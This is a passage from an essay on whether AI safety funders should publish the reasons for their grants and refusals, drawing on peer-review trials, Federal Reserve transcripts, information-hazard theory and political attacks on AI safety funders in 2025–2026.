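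One commenter pointed out that grantmakers usually stop investigating a project once they are fairly sure it falls below their standard, often before they know whether it is harmful. To warn others responsibly, they would have to keep investigating an application they had already decided to decline.

Applicants also can't answer criticism that funders share privately. A commenter called Yellow noted that most of Zhang's reasons against public criticism applied to private criticism too. If publishing a subjective opinion about someone with less power was unfair, Yellow argued, circulating it among funders might be worse because the person couldn't respond. Yellow thought funders should make proven misconduct public and usually drop vaguer doubts.

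Zhang's rules for what to tell other funders were narrower than his critics may have feared. He would not tell them that a proposal had fallen below his standard or that someone's published work was poor, since they could judge these things themselves. Nor would he repeat what an applicant had told him in confidence, such as a family tragedy that had delayed a project. But he would share what he had found out about serious character problems, giving only a general judgment if his sources did not want the details repeated. He would also pass on an outside expert's opinion that a supposedly new idea was already standard in its field.

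An applicant could easily answer an expert's opinion of their idea, so there is little reason to hide it from them. Another commenter was uncomfortable with funders sharing anything they would not also tell the applicant. A general rule against this would prevent many errors, though it would need an exception where telling the applicant would expose someone who had reported misconduct.

### Three ways to refuse

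A funder that declines an application can give no reasons, explain itself privately to the applicant, or publish its reasons if the applicant agrees.

| Policy | What the applicant gets | What other funders get | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | A decision | Nothing, unless they ask | Applicants repeat mistakes, and funders repeat work |
| Private reasons | A chance to correct errors or change the plan | Whatever the applicant passes on | The applicant gives up a good plan because of a hasty opinion |
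| Public reasons with consent | The same, and perhaps comments from others | The reasons and any reply | Other funders copy the refusal |

Zhang's case for giving no reasons is mostly about time. In his 2022 post, he argued that detailed feedback seldom turns a rejected project into an excellent one, because changing someone's plans usually takes careful attention and several calls. Applicants may also give a quick comment too much weight because it comes from a funder. Michael Plant replied that if nearly all grantmakers were too busy to give feedback, applicants would not improve their projects.

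Writing a few sentences to each applicant would take much less time than the feedback Zhang described. In the eleven months to March 2024, LTFF turned down 513 applications that it had not rejected at first sight. Spending fifteen minutes on a short note for each would have taken about 128 hours, or twelve hours a month. That is a real burden for a fund run mainly by part-time managers, and replies from applicants would add to it. A full-time team could manage it more easily, or could write only to the applicants who came closest to getting a grant.

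Reasons given privately to applicants can also help other funders. A commenter who had applied for grants described telling a new funder what an earlier one had said and which parts seemed right. The new funder then hears both the criticism and the applicant's answer, whereas a private channel between grantmakers would leave out the answer. This works for ordinary disagreements about a plan, but an applicant caught faking data won't pass on the funder's reasons, so funders still need some way to warn one another about misconduct.

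Publication with consent suits people who want their plans criticized in public. Dawn Drescher, a co-founder of a platform for public evaluations of AI safety projects, said that most people she had talked to were eager for feedback and didn't see public criticism as a drawback. People who dislike publicity are less likely to talk to someone running such a platform, so her conversations are weak evidence about applicants in general. Some public reasons could help an applicant. If a funder said it had refused only because it couldn't find an expert to assess the project, others would know not to take the refusal as a bad sign.

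Declined applicants may feel pressure to consent to publication because they want to apply to the same funder again and are afraid to seem difficult. The funder could reduce this pressure by asking only after it has made its decision, and by publishing only if the applicant explicitly agrees. But applicants will tend to agree when the reasons are mild or when, like Green-Lowe, they think the reasons make the funder look bad, so the published rejections would not be representative of the funder's rejections as a whole.

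## Whether publicity makes grantmakers less frank

A grantmaker who doesn't want to embarrass an applicant in public can leave out any doubts. Critics of full disclosure expect this to happen whenever grantees, colleagues and opponents will read the reasons. Publicity may also change which grants people make, because an ordinary project is easier to defend than an odd one. If colleagues start giving their real opinions only in conversation, the funder itself will have no record of why it made a grant.

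Publicity can make grantmakers, outside referees and applicants less frank, and can deter some applicants altogether. Grantmakers risk their reputations, but explaining decisions is part of their job. A referee, such as a researcher asked about a colleague's proposal, is usually doing the funder a favor and gains nothing from having a harsh opinion published. Applicants may decide not to apply, as some did with the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), or may leave the weak points out of a proposal that others will read. Withholding referees' names protects the referees, but it doesn't help a grantmaker who has to sign the published explanation.

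### Prat's model

In a 1974 case about President Nixon's confidential conversations, the US Supreme Court wrote that "those who expect public dissemination of their remarks may well temper candor", citing only human experience as evidence. The economist Andrea Prat quotes the ruling in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), which shows how publicity could make decisions worse even when nobody is afraid to speak frankly.

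In Prat's model, an agent makes a decision for a principal. The principal wants the decision to be right and is also trying to judge how capable the agent is, while the agent wants to look capable. In grantmaking, the agent could be a fund manager and the principal a donor.

In an adaptation of Prat's numerical example, a manager chooses between a conventional project and an odd one, each equally likely to be better. Half of all managers are able, but no manager knows whether they are. A weak manager's hunch is no better than a coin toss. An able manager's hunch is always right when the conventional project is better, but no better than a coin toss when the odd one is.

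Managers who follow their hunches are right five times in eight. If donors see only whether the grant succeeded, following the hunch is also a manager's best way to look able, because a success raises the donors' estimate of the chance that the manager is able from 50% to 60%.

Suppose that donors also see which project the manager chose, and expect managers to follow their hunches. The table shows the probability donors would then assign to the manager being able.

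| Manager's choice | If the conventional project was better | If the odd project was better |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional project | 67% | 50% |
| Odd project | 0% | 50% |

The conventional choice never makes a manager look worse than the alternative and sometimes makes them look much better, so every manager makes it regardless of their own hunch. As a result, they are right only half the time, and donors learn nothing about which managers are skilled.

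This result depends on able managers being better at only one kind of judgment. If they also recognized the better odd project at least three times in four, managers could follow their hunches in public, and donors would gain from seeing the choice. Managers also feel pressure to do whatever people expect of an able manager, which may not be the conventional choice. If donors admire long shots, that pressure could push managers toward odd grants.

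In Prat's model, only the fear of visible failure keeps managers from conforming. Prat shows that when results are harder to see, the principal should reveal less about managers' choices. This is a problem for AI safety funders, because outsiders may never learn whether a grant reduced the risk.

But a list of grants already reveals what the manager chose, so the model, taken literally, is an argument against publishing grantees' names at least as much as against publishing reasons. Publishing reasons adds the manager's explanation of the hunch, and a manager who would change a grant to look competent could change the explanation too.

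One remedy that follows from the model is to publish the reasons only once the results are visible. Sweden, for example, releases the internal recommendations behind a public decision only after the government has carried it out. A funder could publish its reasons for a six-month stipend together with the grantee's final report. Outsiders could then compare the two, but it would be too late for them to correct a mistake.

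### Reviewers who expect to be read

Scientific journals have tested how outside referees react to publicity. *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) describes a trial with 125 papers submitted to the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Each paper had two reviewers, and one of them, picked at random, was asked to be identified to the paper's authors. Editors who didn't know which reviewers had agreed to be identified rated the identified reviewers' reports 3.09 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.06 for the anonymous ones. Identification had a clearer effect on willingness to review. Of the reviewers first invited, 35% declined when they would be named and 23% when they would not.

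In a later trial at the same journal, reported in *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted*, van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010) randomly divided 558 papers into two groups. After exclusions, mostly because no invited reviewer had agreed to take part, 471 papers remained. Once reviewers had agreed, the journal told those in one group that their signed reports might appear on its website. Editors' ratings of review quality differed by only 0.04 points between the groups (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.17). Reviewers told of possible publication spent an average of 182 minutes on their reviews, 25 more than the others.

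These results are reassuring about the people who took part, but 55% of those invited to the second trial declined, and the researchers had no normal refusal rate to compare this with. If the people most likely to soften a public review declined, the trial could not detect the softening. This problem may have shrunk as reviewers got used to signing. According to *Is open peer review the fairest system?*, only a handful of reviewers a year gave signing as their reason for declining to review for the *BMJ*.

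Quality scores also don't fully measure frankness, because the scoring form had no item for how critical a review was and could not show whether the criticism was correct. The reviewers' recommendations are a more direct measure. In 1999, named reviewers recommended publishing 56% of papers and anonymous reviewers 51%. In the later trial, reviewers who expected their reviews to be published recommended publishing 62% and the others 57%. Both differences are in the direction critics of disclosure would predict, but either could easily be due to chance.

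A much larger study, *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019), found no general shift toward leniency when five journals published their reviews in a trial. It examined 18,525 reviews from before and during the trial. Reviewers couldn't opt out of publication but could choose whether to reveal their names. The study found no significant overall effect on recommendations, on the time reviewers took or on the tone of the reports. The share of invited reviewers who accepted fell from 43.6% to 30.9%, but the researchers attributed this to a longer trend, and five similar journals that didn't publish reports showed the same decline.

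Only 8.1% of these reviewers agreed to reveal their names, and their recommendations were noticeably more favorable. They chose after writing their reviews, so those who had written kind ones probably had more reason to sign. Reviewers seem to mind being named more than having their reviews read, though this varies a lot. At the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, 76% of 322 reviewers agreed to sign, and the signed reports scored 5.5% higher for quality, according to *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers*. But in a survey of only twelve software engineering reviewers, described in *The academic impact of Open Science*, most said they would write more "bland and cautious" reviews under their own names and avoid questions of novelty.

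A funder can publish a referee's opinion without the referee's name, as the five journals did. In 2019 Matt Wage, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, cited the good impression of "an EA academic we trust" in support of a grant. Withholding the name protected the academic, but donors couldn't judge how much weight to give the opinion.

### Evidence from grant review

Grant reviewers may react to publicity differently from journal reviewers, who don't hand out money. The Good Science Project wants public research funders to disclose review scores and parts of unfunded applications. It expects funders to spread their money across more lines of research if they know that outsiders can see their decisions. This is only a prediction, but it is the opposite of the narrowing that critics of disclosure fear.

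Some of the reasons grantmakers would be reluctant to publish may also be ones that shouldn't affect their decisions. *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*, a study funded by the US National Institutes of Health, found that removing identifying details from grant applications cut the gap between the scores of white and Black scientists by about half, because white scientists scored worse without the details. One possible explanation is that reviewers think better of a proposal when they recognize a respected name. The experiment didn't test publicity, but if a grantmaker would be embarrassed to publish "I know the lab" as a reason, having to publish might lead to a better decision.

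### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The best evidence about decision-makers themselves comes from the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates. The committee had taped its meetings since the 1970s, and its members believed that staff erased the tapes. In October 1993 most of them learned that staff had kept written transcripts. The Federal Reserve's chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", but under pressure from Congress the Federal Reserve agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay. Members correctly assumed that it would do the same with future ones.

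In 1993, members of the FOMC, the Federal Reserve committee that sets interest rates, learned that their meetings had been transcribed, and the Fed soon agreed to publish the transcripts. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software to compare what 19 members said in the four years before and after this discovery. They found that the meetings became more scripted. In the discussion of policy, the average member made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions, but spoke 30% more words.

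Other things changed in the 1990s too, so the researchers also compared newer members with veterans, who had less need to prove themselves. The table shows how much more newer members changed their behavior than colleagues with twenty more years at the Federal Reserve did, as a percentage of the average before 1993.

| Measure | Prepared remarks on the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
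| Numbers mentioned | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | No clear difference | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear difference | −52% |
| Overlap with colleagues' topics, on one measure | −7% | +5.5% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | Not measured | +3.5% |

Newer members therefore came better prepared and covered more topics in their prepared remarks. But once Greenspan had stated his preferred policy, they spoke in a few long statements, asked fewer questions and stayed closer to what their colleagues said.

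Hansen and colleagues think the better preparation mattered more. After 1993, the topics newer members raised became a better guide to what their colleagues, and Greenspan in particular, would discuss at the next meeting. The newer members' influence rose by between 0.8% and 12.4%, depending on the measure. That doesn't show they were right, and the researchers don't claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

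Transcripts also can't show what people stopped saying in the room. Members of the Board of Governors, who work with the chairman in Washington, cast 208 dissenting votes from 1957 to 2013, only four of them after 1993. Calomiris (2020) argues that the committee settles potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. Lacker (2024) finds it striking that nobody on the committee dissented between September 2020 and June 2022, when economists elsewhere disagreed widely. Publication may be only part of the reason for so few dissents. Hansen and colleagues' results became stronger when they left out the governors other than Greenspan, so private talks between him and the other governors probably don't explain the changes they measured.

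### What carries over to AI safety

A grant rationale is more like the prepared remarks than the live debate, since one person usually writes it after thinking the matter over. The Federal Reserve's experience therefore offers some encouragement for publishing rationales but counts against publishing the discussions that lead to them. The Bank of England makes a similar distinction. Its rate-setting committee debates freely on the first day of a meeting and reads out prepared statements on the second, and it publishes transcripts of only the second day, eight years later.

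The pressure to be polite is probably stronger in AI safety than it was in any of these studies. Only a few dozen people choose AI safety grants full-time, by Hazell's estimate, and many of them know the applicants. Both *BMJ* trials were run at a large general journal, and van Rooyen and colleagues thought its wide pool of reviewers made feuds less likely than in a small research community. A referee who publicly criticizes an alignment researcher may soon need that person's help or want a job at the same organization.

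If junior grantmakers react as the newer committee members did, they will fear publicity the most. A funder could address this by publishing reasons under its own name rather than theirs. But the newer members also prepared more when they expected the public to read their words, and junior grantmakers would have less reason to do so if their names weren't on the published reasons.

### Habryka's rationales

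The strongest counterexample, the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 report, comes from the same small field. Oliver Habryka thought that funders in effective altruism gave little feedback, so he set out to include his biggest hesitations in the report. He wrote that he had doubts about Alex Turner's line of research and knew little about the team behind the Harry Potter book grant, and both applicants could read what he wrote. The book grant also shows that publicity doesn't always push grantmakers toward safe choices, since few grants are harder to defend to strangers. Habryka expected readers to find some of his explanations hard to follow, and he apologized in advance instead of substituting easier ones.

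The rest of the report suggests that much of this frankness was due to Habryka himself. All the managers wrote for the same readers, yet the entries by Matt Wage and Helen Toner contain almost no doubts. Their entries are also much shorter, and the fund explained that managers had different amounts of time, so they may have had doubts they didn't write down. Alex Zhu did disclose that he had co-founded a company with one of the researchers he recommended.

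The manager who was most excited about a grant usually wrote its entry, so readers learned of a colleague's skepticism only if that manager chose to report it. A fund could fix this by asking whoever scored the grant lowest to add two sentences.

Habryka's doubts were also easier to publish than some, because he criticized Turner's research direction but praised the way Turner worked and recommended the grant. Saying publicly that an applicant seems careless or dishonest is harder, although an LTFF manager did publish concerns about a chief executive's integrity in 2023. These examples show that a grantmaker can be frank in public, but readers can't tell from an entry what its author left out.

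### Asking readers to be kinder

MathiasKB predicted that critics would seize on any error in Open Philanthropy's analyses, and concluded that funders could be more open only if readers expected less of them. MathiasKB thought the movement needed plenty of criticism but less condemnation. Someone who had written entries for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) agreed, and said they had tried to act on this view by publishing their own rough evaluations.

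Others in the discussion thought readers were already fairer than that. GiveWell has often revised its estimates in response to public criticism, and people still respect it. One participant doubted that harsh readers could much harm Open Philanthropy, whose main donor largely agreed with its strategy. But GiveWell's errors are mostly in numbers, such as malaria deaths, and errors of that kind don't embarrass a colleague.

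In Prat's model, managers feel pressure to conform because people revise their opinion of them. If readers never did this, the pressure would disappear, but donors could no longer tell good managers from bad ones. Readers would do better to judge a manager on twenty grants instead of one. A manager could then admit a serious doubt about a single grant without much harm to their reputation.

People may need privacy for some kinds of thinking, even when their readers are kind. In the discussion of Karnofsky's 2017 essay, a commenter said that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had held conversations in which people could talk nonsense without being criticized. Karnofsky saw the value of this but thought it belonged in private, given the risks of being badly wrong in public. The commenter replied that people who are cautious in public are usually cautious in private too.

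### A frank note and a public one

A funder can try to get the benefits of both frankness and publicity by writing a frank internal note and a shorter public one, as Open Philanthropy did. Apart from the extra work, the main problem is that the published reasons may differ from the ones the funder acted on.

If the public note only leaves things out, such as a referee's name or an applicant's illness, readers know less but can still rely on what they read. Publishing a different reason from the real one is much worse. For example, a grantmaker might support a researcher mainly because a trusted friend recommended them, but publish a note praising the research plan. Critics could then show that the plan is hopeless without changing the funder's mind, and donors would wrongly expect the next grant to go to someone with a good plan. Habryka noticed the temptation to do this when he warned that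 more defensible arguments existed for some of his grants.

Internal notes may not stay private either. The Federal Reserve's committee members did not know that anyone would ever read their words, but the public can now read transcripts going back to the 1970s. Grantmakers who fear a leak may become guarded in their internal notes too, or stop writing them. The funder could not then check later whether its expectations had come true.

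A funder could keep its public notes close to its internal ones by adopting a rule that it may shorten an internal note for publication but not add reasons to it. The rule could also require the funder either to publish its most serious doubt or to tell readers that it was withholding one. An outside evaluator could then compare the two versions for a random sample of grants. If one public note in five gave a reason missing from the internal one, a sample of ten would include at least one such note about 89% of the time. The evaluator could publish the number of mismatches without revealing anyone's private doubts.

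## Information hazards and political opponents

Publishing a funder's reasons can be risky even when they are frank and fair to the applicant. A reader might learn from them how to cause a disaster, or a political opponent might learn how to defeat the grantee. Funders can describe both kinds of information as "sensitive", but the two risks require different precautions.

### Reasons that point to a dangerous method

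In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of his types could apply to a grant rationale. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details, because a capable person can work them out. An attention hazard arises when someone makes already public information more dangerous by drawing attention to it.

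A funder has little reason to include dangerous data when it explains a grant, but it might reveal a dangerous idea. For example, it might explain why it paid for a defense by describing a new way an attacker could use an AI tool in biology. The most likely mistake is probably drawing attention to an approach that attackers would find useful. Suppose a funder supports a test of whether AI models help untrained people with laboratory work. If it explains that earlier models were most useful at one particular stage, it tells an attacker where to start. Bostrom points out that attackers have countless options to search through, and that defenders do part of the search for them by discussing their own greatest vulnerabilities.

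A rationale would probably rarely reveal more than the grantee's own publications, though there appears to be no count of how often this happens. Many AI safety grants pay for training, theory or policy research, and Oliver Habryka's doubts about impact measures would not help an attacker. When a project involves a dangerous capability, the grantee's paper usually contains far more technical detail than a funder would write. FAR.AI, for example, had already disclosed the Gemini problem that Founders Pledge cited.

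The exceptions are mostly grants for work that the grantee hasn't published yet or will never publish. A funder that compares hundreds of proposals may also have a ranking of threats that no grantee has published.

About 27% of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees in the year to March 2024 wanted anonymity or no public report, and Linchuan Zhang thought dangerous research was seldom the reason. Even if it accounted for half of these requests, it affected fewer than one grantee in seven. A single disclosure could do great harm, since nobody can make readers forget a method. That is a reason to withhold parts of a few rationales, but not to stop writing the rest.

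### Open Philanthropy's worries in 2016

Bostrom calls information that strengthens an opponent an "enemy hazard". When Open Philanthropy stopped explaining every grant in 2016, Karnofsky gave three reasons for caution in controversial areas. Details of grantees' plans, especially on policy, could help people with opposing goals anticipate the grantees' actions. Opponents could also harass the funder. People could misinterpret the funder's thinking, which would make it less attractive as an employer, funder or partner, and it might lose the advice of experts.

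He gave AI as an example of the last risk. Some people would see Open Philanthropy as alarmist and opposed to technology, and others would see it as overconfident and obsessed with technology. He thought the organization had largely managed this risk so far, but only by putting a lot of time and care into its public communications.

For some grants, the same worries applied even to publishing the recipient, amount and date. Open Philanthropy would generally delay listing such a grant "until and unless" it had settled on a good way to communicate about it. Karnofsky expected these cases to be rare, but he set no time limit, so a delay could become permanent.

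Only the worry about tactics is clearly a reason to withhold the rationale for a grant. Withholding the rationale doesn't prevent harassment, since a harasser needs only the grantee's name, and people can misread a grant when the funder explains too little.

### What journalists and campaigners used

In 2023 Politico reported on Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington. *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, The New American's hostile summary of the report, said Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The charge depends on who paid the fellows and where they worked, which a reporter can learn from grant listings and staff pages without knowing the funder's reasons for its grants.

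The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for fellowships at news organizations, attracted similar attention in late 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* traced the center's money to donors worried about AI and noted that NBC had disclosed the Future of Life Institute's support for the center. In Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, the center replied that it kept a strict firewall between its funding and its fellows' work.

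Amuse on X's hostile newsletter *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It* relied on the organizations' own websites and US tax filings. It conceded that the center did not deny its funding, but argued that a funder doesn't need to edit a story if it can choose journalists who already agree with it. The writer was waiting to hear whether the center would support someone who saw AI as an industrial revolution rather than an apocalypse, and planned to treat a refusal as evidence of bias.

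This criticism is about the center's reasons, so publishing them could help settle it. The newsletter would have had a harder case to make if the center had explained that it chose each fellow for their reporting. The newsletter could have quoted a rationale saying that a fellow took the risk of extinction seriously, whereas a single refusal would prove very little.

In 2026 the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, attacked the whole network of donors. Its summary, *The $43 Billion Machine*, put their spending so far at $5.9 billion and their public pledges at another $37.8 billion, so about 86% of the total was money they had not yet given. The summary also cited $3.9 billion in grants by Coefficient Giving. Much of that must have gone to other causes, since Coefficient Giving committed little more than half a billion dollars to technical AI safety and related work in 2024 and 2025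 combined.

The *New York Post* then misreported another of the figures. The Bull Moose Project had counted $611 million in political giving, 99.8% of it to Democrats. The *Post* described this as $611 million for candidates, "dark money groups" and AI safety organizations, and said 99.8% of the candidates were Democrats. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the newspaper's account deceptive. These were misreadings of totals, which a funder can guard against by labeling each grant with its cause, without giving reasons.

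Published reasons would matter more to an accusation in the *Stanford Review*, a student newspaper. In *INVESTIGATION*, Wang (2026) alleged that effective altruists had planned a campaign for an AI slowdown through a network of political committees, philanthropies and advocacy groups. Grant listings can show that two groups have the same funder, but not that they agreed on a plan. If a funder wrote that it hoped two grantees would coordinate their lobbying, that would be much better evidence of a plan, and it would also reveal their tactics. Open Philanthropy described this danger in 2016.

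### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI sought unpublished documents from its critics. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of the company as part of its legal battle with Elon Musk. The nonprofits considered the demands too broad and saw them as intimidation. One was the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*, reported that its founder and only employee, Tyler Johnston, learned from his roommate that a man was at the door with legal papers.

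OpenAI demanded the group's communications with journalists, among other things, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, said the company was looking for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. In The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary complained that the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them".

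The company said it wanted to know who had paid the groups, which is the kind of information a grant listing contains. It did not need a published rationale to become suspicious. The subpoenas also show that a funder may not be able to keep its reasons private by leaving them off its website, because an opponent in a lawsuit may be able to demand its internal notes. These are usually franker than anything the funder would have published.

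### Politicians and officials

*This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that senior figures in the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism in September 2026. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and one of its under secretaries called the ideology dangerous. According to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026), opponents of regulation were using such attacks to discredit wider public anxiety about AI.

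These officials objected to a set of beliefs, not to particular grants. Forlini did use a 2024 survey that the movement had published about itself, in which 70% of members leaned left and the average age was 32.4. Such figures make the movement easier to caricature, but they have nothing to do with grant rationales.

Formal inquiries have also relied on other records. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published a letter in which Senator Ted Cruz argued that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, should have registered as a foreign agent. His footnotes cite company registers, staff pages and the center's annual report, but no funder's listing or rationale. The annual report was his source for the claim that the center's staff had lobbied policymakers in Washington. A group that describes its political successes to impress donors may be helping its opponents more than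 its funder would by publishing reasons for the grant.

The inquiries of 2026 mostly concerned opposition to data centers and alleged Chinese influence. Six members of the House asked the Justice Department to investigate in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026). They relied on think-tank reports, press articles and testimony, and named no AI safety funder. A similar request from Senator Tom Cotton (2026) came closer to AI safety. It mentioned a panel on "the existential threat of AI" and described two of the four speakers as affiliates of the Chinese government.

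ICNL's *Congressional Investigations*, a selective tracker of inquiries into American nonprofits, lists no letters to AI safety funders from late March to October 2026. It does show how Congress treats funders it distrusts. In July, two House committees asked the New Israel Fund for documents about its awards to a list of organizations. In September, another committee asked Bloomberg Philanthropies about its grants to environmental advocates.

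The Senate Finance Committee (2026) published a letter objecting to reported plans by Treasury officials to review the tax-exempt status of groups in other fields, such as the Open Society Foundations, before the midterm elections. If officials reviewed AI safety funders, they could ask for private files too.

Critics in these episodes used names, amounts, tax filings and grantees' own publications much more than funders' reasons. This is only weak evidence that publishing reasons is harmless, because by 2023 the larger AI safety funders were publishing very few full explanations, so critics had little to quote.

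### Whether silence helps

Those who want more disclosure reply that secrecy also increases suspicion. In September 2026 Republicans on a House committee asked the tax authority to investigate the Middle East Children's Alliance. According to ICNL's summary, they complained in part that the charity had stopped voluntarily naming its foreign grantees. A funder that withdraws its grant listings after an attack could face the same complaint.

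Something similar happened to Humans First, a campaign for AI oversight that appeals to Trump's supporters. More than 60 Trump loyalists signed its letter calling on him to examine powerful new AI models before their release. But effective altruists had helped start the campaign, and the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported that some of Trump's allies wondered whether wealthy interests were hiding behind it.

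Openness about funding doesn't stop attacks. In *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*, the AI policy publication Transformer examined Build American AI, a group that opposes AI safety advocates. The group's director, Nathan Leamer, responded by accusing Transformer's own funders of an "ideological crusade". Transformer printed the accusation with a link to its full list of donors, so readers could at least check who they were. In *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*, Transformer asked its own side to disclose their donors too, and noted that an opposing political committee disclosed all of its donors.

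Naming the donors answers O'Leary's question, but to answer the newsletter's, the Tarbell Center would have to explain how it chose its fellows. Likewise, if Open Philanthropy had published a full explanation of the Washington fellowships in advance, covering who chose the placements and what it expected of the fellows, critics would have had to respond to its account or ignore it. This would have helped only if undecided readers could accept the true reasons. Officials who reject the whole philosophy would probably not have changed their minds.

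Some effective altruists seem to think they should explain themselves more. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes a movement responding to accusations of alarmism and cult-like behavior. But a general defense of effective altruism won't explain to a congressional aide why a funder paid a particular colleague's salary.

### A public map of the field

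A database can help opponents even if every fact in it is already public, because it saves them the work of searching. When Brooks announced grantmaking.ai in April 2026, Chris Leong asked how thoroughly the team had analyzed the downsides of giving every organization a profile. Brooks asked whether Leong meant that a more legible field would be easier to help "as well as attack", and said that anyone who wanted to stay out could. He then listed some risks he considered manageable, including poor reviews, harm from public criticism and people gaming the platform, but didn't mention attacks by opponents. Leong replied that he would explain his concerns privately first.

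Opponents may benefit most from the information that organizations add themselves. The team fills in profiles from public sources, then invites organizations to add details such as how long their money will last and where else they have applied. A company could use these details to identify critics that could not afford a long legal fight. Brooks was considering showing negative comments only to verified funders, and the site could restrict financial details in the same way.

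### Redaction, delay and outside review

Redaction works best when the danger lies in a detail, as in Zhang's entry on the anonymous biosecurity researcher. It works less well when the general idea is dangerous. An obvious gap can also attract attention. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, citing *Spycatcher*, a dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. A funder could reduce this problem by putting the same notice on every biosecurity entry, saying that it may have left out technical details. Readers would know the entries might be incomplete, but the notice wouldn't show them which ones mattered most.

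Delaying publication suits political tactics because they go out of date. A plan to win over a committee is little use to opponents once the committee has voted. The funder could publish its reasons after the vote or after two years, whichever came first. Delay is much less useful for a dangerous biological method, which may be just as dangerous in two years. Delay also makes corrections less valuable.

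Neither remedy does much to prevent misreading. For that, the funder usually needs to explain its reasons more clearly. If the worry is harassment, the funder can publish its reasons without naming staff or junior grantees.

For the few grants it can't safely explain at all, a funder could use a confidential outside reviewer, as Jason proposed during the argument about Helena. The reviewer would need to understand the danger, whether biological or political, and should not depend on the funder for money. Such people are scarce in a small field. Each extra reader also makes a leak slightly more likely, and an opponent might be able to subpoena the reviewer too.

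### What a broad exception can hide

The term "information hazard" is too broad to use as a rule for secrecy. Bostrom counts the embarrassment hazard as one type, the risk that embarrassing facts about someone will damage their reputation. He also notes that the police learning a criminal's location is an information hazard from the criminal's point of view. A funder that withheld everything the term covers could hide any grant that had gone badly.

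Open Philanthropy's 2016 rule has a similar weakness. It let staff delay listing a grant that posed a serious risk of misinterpretation and would be difficult and time-consuming to explain. The purchase of Wytham Abbey would arguably have met that test, though Open Philanthropy blamed a backlog for the missing entry. The rule's wording covers not only sensible purchases that the public would misunderstand, but also bad ones that it would judge correctly.

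Karnofsky argued that a damaged reputation could reduce the good Open Philanthropy did in the long run. That may be true, but a funder that accepts this as a reason for secrecy will have the strongest case for hiding its worst grants, because those would damage its reputation most.

A narrower rule would require the funder, for each piece of information it withheld, to record who could use it to cause harm and what that harm would be. Harm to the funder's own reputation would not be a valid reason. Someone other than the grant's investigator would approve each exception and set a date to review it.

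The funder could also publish how many exceptions it had made on each ground. Suppose it makes 200 grants a year and withholds its reasons for three because of dangerous biology and for five because of pending legislation. These numbers are believable, and an attacker would learn almost nothing from them. If it instead withheld its reasons for 60 grants as "sensitive", donors could fairly ask whether most of those reasons were merely awkward.
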